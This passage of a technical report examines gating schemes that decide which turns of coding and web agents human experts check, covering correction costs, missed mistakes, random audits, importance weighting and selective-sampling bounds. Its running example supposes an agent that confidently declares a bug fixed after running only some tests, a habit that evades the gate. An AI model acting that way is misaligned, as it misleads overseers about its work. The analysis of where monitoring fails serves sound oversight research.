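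The person may not need to be a leading specialist. In a separate analysis of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people who knew more about the subject succeeded more often, but experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. The analysis doesn't show whether intermediate users would give equally good corrections for training.

### What a team can expect

CowCorpus gives a rough estimate of how long human actions take on the web. People spent 23.9 seconds acting in the average shared task and 13.8 in the average task of their own, or about 15 seconds per action. But they also had to watch the agent work, for 93 seconds in the shared tasks and 72 in the others. With that time included, each human action took about 73 seconds of the user's time in the shared tasks and 95 in the others. These runs lasted only seven to nine steps and used familiar kinds of websites, so corrections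 to a coding agent will probably take longer.

| What the person supplies | Human time | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto of a command | Not measured | 13.6% of dangerous commands rejected |
| Verdict on a finished web run | About 4 minutes | 13 of 24 wrong answers caught |
| Location of the decisive mistake | Not measured | Two people chose the same step 40% of the time |
| Detailed label for one step | About 4.5 minutes | Kappa of 0.85 to 0.99 |
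| Hint or edit | Not measured | Not measured |
| Web action | 15 seconds, or 73 to 95 with watching | Not measured |
| Full turn with reasoning | Not measured | Not measured |

The gaps are largest for hints, edits and full turns, the most useful forms of help for imitation learning. None of these studies measured how often a person's replacement action was better than the agent's own, as Teegavarapu and colleagues did for robot takeovers, or compared an agent trained on people's corrections with an otherwise identical agent trained without them. Anthropic's figures show when users of a production agent step in, but not whether training on their corrections would improve the agent.

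A team with a system like ByteDance's could fill several of these gaps with little extra work. It could record how long each step takes and whether the annotator accepts the suggestion, and occasionally insert a wrong action to test whether the annotator notices. For a sample of overridden steps, it could also run the agent once from its own action and once from the annotator's. Comparing the two success rates would show how much corrections help in the runs where people give them.

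## Which mistakes does a gate miss, and what does it cost to find them?

A gate controls which turns an expert sees, and therefore which mistakes the expert can correct. Suppose a coding agent has learned to declare a bug fixed, with complete confidence, after running only the tests for the file it edited. A gate based on uncertainty stays closed, so nobody labels the turn. The next round of training doesn't correct the habit, and the gate stays closed again. The habit can survive every round without showing up in the team's data, which have a selection bias because they contain only turns at which the gate opened.

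Confidence is a poor guide to such mistakes. Cai and colleagues' variance gate missed a dangerous moment on the road, and *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* gives a reason for similar misses in long derivations. After a wrong step, the later steps often follow correctly from the wrong value, so high confidence in each of them is justified. Similarly, an agent that wrongly believes the bug is in linter.py can make a series of sensible edits to that file, and a gate that judges each turn separately may let them all through.

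*TRACER* (2026) points out that token-level confidence can also stay high while an agent repeats itself or misuses tools. Its risk score therefore takes the highest of four measurements: how surprising the text is, repetition, mismatches between actions and replies, and poor coordination with the user. Using more signals should leave fewer mistakes unflagged, but the team can't tell from the score how many remain.

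### 4,000 turns and 200 checks

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs of 40 turns each, and 200 of these 4,000 turns are mistakes. An expert has time to check 200 turns and recognises every mistake among them. The gate flags 400 turns, and 120 of them are mistakes. The other 80 mistakes are spread over the 3,600 unflagged turns.

| Turns the expert checks | Mistakes found | Of these, mistakes the gate missed |
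| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 at random from all 4,000 | 10 | 4 |
| 200 flagged | 60 | 0 |
| 180 flagged and 20 unflagged | 54.4 | 0.4 |

With the gate, the expert finds six times as many mistakes per check. But unless the gate changes, the expert will never see the 80 mistakes it didn't flag, and would correct only 60 per cent of all mistakes even with time to check all 400 flagged turns. The expert can't tell from the flagged turns how many mistakes the gate missed, because 200 of those turns would contain 60 mistakes whether it had missed 80 or 800.

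If the expert moves 20 checks a round from flagged to unflagged turns, those checks find an average of 0.4 mistakes instead of six. In any one round, the chance that they find nothing is 64 per cent. After ten rounds, however, the expert has checked 200 unflagged turns and should have found about four mistakes. At that rate, the gate would miss about 72 mistakes a round, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 20 to 180. This estimate is rough and assumes that the gate's misses stay much the same while the learner changes, but it is enough to rule out a gate that misses almost nothing.

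An expert has to check an average of 45 random unflagged turns to find one mistake the gate missed, compared with 3.3 flagged turns to find one it caught. At the earlier illustrative rates, checking a random turn in a run the expert hasn't read takes 5.1 minutes, so finding a missed mistake takes nearly four hours and finding a flagged one takes 17 minutes.

Two other methods find missed mistakes using less of the expert's time. An expert who has read a run as far as a flagged turn can judge an earlier, unflagged turn in about one extra minute. These checks miss runs without a flagged turn, so some of the random checks have to cover those runs. A program can also find, without the expert, runs that fail the project's tests even though the gate flagged nothing in them. The gate probably missed a mistake in these runs.

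The estimate is also too low if experts overlook mistakes. In the Magentic-UI study, people caught only 13 of 24 wrong answers. At that rate, if experts found four mistakes, there would be seven or eight in total.

### What happens without random checks

*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) tested the value of random checks directly. The learner labels a sentence one word at a time. When its prediction is uncertain, the label can come from a simple heuristic, such as a small dictionary, or from the expert, which was a simulated annotator. A classifier predicts whether the expert would disagree with the heuristic's label. If it predicts disagreement, the expert supplies the label. Otherwise, the learner trains on the heuristic's label, and the classifier gets no feedback on whether its prediction was wrong.

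Computer scientists call this kind of problem apple tasting, because the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to taste it. The solution is to taste some of the apples that look bad, with probability

√((m + 1)/t),

where t is the number of apples tasted so far and m is the number of mistakes. After 100 tastings and three mistakes, the probability is 0.2. If there are still only three mistakes after 400 tastings, it falls to 0.1. The checks become rarer as the classifier proves itself, but they never stop. Brantley and colleagues keep a separate count for each label the cheap labeller can give, so that good results on a common label don't hide errors on a rare one.

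Without these checks, the learner improved faster at first but ended with a much lower score on two of three tasks, finding names in English text and finding key phrases in scientific papers. The checks made no difference on the third task, tagging parts of speech in Greek. Even with the checks, the name-finding system never quite matched a version that asked the expert whenever it was uncertain. Brantley and colleagues think the classifier became overconfident too soon, especially about words that were not names.

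Missed mistakes would probably do less harm with an ordinary gate, because they would leave gaps in its data, while in this experiment they add wrong labels. The experiment is closer to methods that treat a supervisor's silence as approval, such as the one by Spencer and colleagues.

### Weighting by the chance of a check

Pooling the results of flagged and random checks would give a misleading error rate. In the example, the expert finds 54.4 mistakes in 200 checks, or 27 per cent, when the true rate is 5 per cent. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, correct for this by dividing each result by the probability of the check that produced it:

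estimated loss = (1/n) × Σ (Q_i / p_i) × loss_i.

Here n is the number of turns, p_i is the probability that the expert checks turn i, and Q_i is 1 if the expert checked it and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average because Q_i/p_i averages 1.

The expert checks 180 of 400 flagged turns, so each mistake found there stands for 400/180, or about 2.2 mistakes. Each unflagged turn has a 1 in 180 chance of being checked, so a mistake found there stands for 180. On average, the expert finds 54 mistakes in flagged turns and 0.44 in unflagged turns, which gives an estimate of 54 × 2.2 + 0.44 × 180 ≈ 200 mistakes, the correct total.

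If a turn has no chance of a check, Q_i is always 0 and no weight can make up for it. A very small chance isn't much better. In a typical single round, the example gives an estimate of 120 mistakes if the expert finds none among the unflagged turns, and 300 if he or she finds one. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all M candidate models are within

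(√2 / p_min) × √((log M + log(2/δ)) / n)

of the truth, where p_min is the smallest probability of a check. Checking 200 of the 4,000 turns at random gives every turn a probability of 1/20. With the gate, p_min falls to 1/180, so the bound is nine times as wide, and it would take 81 times as many turns to make up the difference. This is a worst case, but it explains why *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) calls weighted estimates reliable only when their variance is not too large.

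The same weights can correct the training loss, but then a single correction from an unflagged turn would count as much as 81 corrections from flagged turns. A language model might memorise that one correction. It seems safer to use the full weights to evaluate the gate and to cap them in training.

The method also requires known probabilities. Human-gated schemes don't have them, and ConformalDAgger had to assume one. STI-OPD decides takeovers by a coin toss with a known probability. A takeover is possible on any turn with some disagreement, but its probability is close to zero where a confident learner and its teacher agree.

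Weights also don't undo a takeover's effect on the rest of the run, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes about STI-OPD. If the expert takes over at turn 10, turn 20 is different from the one the learner would have reached alone. Random checks therefore measure the learner best in finished runs where nobody intervened.

### When is it safe to skip a turn?

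A learner can safely skip a question if every policy the expert might be following would choose the same action. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, turn this idea into a rule. At each state, their learner calculates two numbers:

- The margin is the probability its current model gives to the best action, minus the probability it gives to the second best.
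- The spread, Δ, is the largest distance between the current model's prediction here and that of any other model that is still close enough to the learner's past predictions on labelled states.

The learner asks if

margin ≤ 2γΔ,

where γ depends on how the model turns scores into probabilities. With two actions, the rule can be simplified to asking when the margin is no larger than the amount by which another plausible model could change it.

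Suppose the learner gives config.py a probability of 0.65 and linter.py 0.35, a margin of 0.3. If another plausible model could change the margin by 0.4, it might prefer linter.py, so the learner asks. If no plausible model could change it by more than 0.1, they all prefer config.py and the learner doesn't ask. The learner also asks when its margin is 0.9 if the labels so far allow a change of 1.0. A gate based only on confidence would skip that turn.

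The proof for skipped turns assumes that the expert's model is one of the candidates. That model then remains plausible with high probability, because the labels come from it. The learner skips a question only when all plausible models prefer the same action, so the expert's model prefers that action too.

Suppose there are M candidate models and the expert's preferred action always leads the second best by more than ε. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the learner's total extra loss over all its runs is then at most

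T² × log M / ε²,

and the number of questions is at most d times that. The factor d, called the eluder dimension, measures how long a sequence of states can be in which the earlier ones never settle the answer to the next. Neither bound grows with the number of runs, apart from the logarithmic factors, so questions become steadily rarer. The numbers are still enormous. With 40 turns, a million candidates and a lead of 0.5, the first bound is about 88,000 wasted turns, or 2,200 whole runs.

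The assumption about a clear lead is fairly mild because it applies only to states that the expert's best policy would visit, not to the unusual ones the learner gets into. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a driver who knows what to do on familiar roads but may be unsure in an emergency. For language agents, however, even states on the expert's own path often lack a clear lead. Programmers start looking for a bug in different ways, for example, so no first action is clearly ahead. Each such turn adds T to the bound, as much as losing a whole run, so the bound is uninformative if every run has one.

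The other assumption, that the expert's policy is among the candidates, is at least as doubtful when a small model learns from a person. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that some earlier methods relying on a perfect candidate may never find the best one available, even with unlimited labels. Their rule sets the probability of a check to the largest difference in loss between any two candidates not yet ruled out. The rule is designed to find only the best candidate, so it doesn't need a perfect one. But its guarantee covers a fixed stream of examples, not states that change as the learner does.

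Sekhari and colleagues also prove that a large number of questions is sometimes unavoidable. In the hard case, each of many candidates matches the expert everywhere except in a different single state. Labels in other states can't rule out any candidate, so the expert has to check each of those states. An agent that handles most projects well but always misreads one rare file format presents the same difficulty.

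In a simple test, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the method matched learners that asked every time while asking far fewer questions. Nobody can search all the plausible versions of a language model this way. An ensemble is a rough substitute for the spread of those versions, but five networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer.

### Is choosing better than picking at random?

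Several studies suggest that random selection is hard to beat with language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares it with an uncertainty-based method for choosing training pairs. Models with up to 7 billion parameters were trained on pairs of their own answers, with a judge model picking the better answer in each pair. The uncertainty-based method took about 20 times as long per round but had no consistent advantage in how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's.

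The uncertainty-based method did help when training was fragile. With two of the judges, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on random pairs lost an average of about 10 to 12 points on general ability tests because some runs collapsed, while the same model trained on chosen pairs lost almost nothing. The study tested only one selection method, and others do better. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) selected pairs with a large predicted gap in quality and matched or beat fixed selection methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (2025) tested seven strategies on ten language tasks and found that none was best everywhere, but that starting with a varied set of examples beat a random start in the early rounds.

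These results don't carry over directly to correcting agents, because a model can learn something from most pairs of answers, while most of a competent agent's turns are already right. If a share b of turns are mistakes, a perfect gate finds 1/b times as many mistakes per check as random selection. That is twice as many when half the turns are wrong, 20 times at 5 per cent and 100 times at 1 per cent. Gates therefore matter most once mistakes are rare. Early in training, when mistakes are common, few random checks are wasted, which may partly explain why Li and Zhang's STAGGER does well with one random label per run.

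Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), in *SynAct*, provide evidence for choosing turns in agent runs. Their agent attempts each task eight times, and the system groups the moments at which different attempts reached the same state. It then scores each such state by how much the action taken there tells us about how the run ended:

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A),

where A is the action, O is the final outcome and H is entropy in bits. Suppose all eight runs reach the same search result, four open config.py and later edit it, and four open linter.py and edit that. The outcome has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing the action removes all of it, so the score is 1. If all eight end with the same edit, the score is 0. A gate based on disagreement between runs would treat the two cases alike.

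The outcome here is what the agent finally did, not whether it succeeded, so the score also works on tasks where every attempt fails, as long as the attempts fail in different ways. With equal budgets, selecting decisions by this score worked better than selecting them at random, by disagreement between actions, or by success. The expert was a Claude Opus model that turned the selected decisions into a short written rule. The agent was given the rule but not retrained, so the result may not hold for corrections used as training data.

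Like other gates, SynAct misses mistakes that the agent makes every time. If the agent makes the same wrong choice in all eight runs, SynAct has no other action to compare it with and gives the state no score. SynAct also ignores any action that the agent takes in fewer than two runs, so if the agent takes the right action only a tenth of the time, there is an 81 per cent chance that SynAct leaves it out.

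A team may need fewer random checks if it spreads them over different kinds of turn. In *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*, Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025) did something similar with single questions. They gave every type of task a small minimum, such as five labels, and divided the rest in inverse proportion to the model's confidence. This matched or beat the best existing methods. They point out that an earlier method, which labels the most uncertain tasks first, would use its whole budget on the hardest ones.

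For a coding agent, the types of turn could be searches, edits, test runs and final answers. Suppose 50 of the 80 missed mistakes are cases where the agent declares success too early, and that this happens in the final turn of half the runs. Twenty checks spread across all unflagged turns would find an average of 0.4 missed mistakes. Five checks reserved for unflagged final turns would find an average of at least 2.5, with at least a 97 per cent chance of finding one or more premature declarations of success in the first round.
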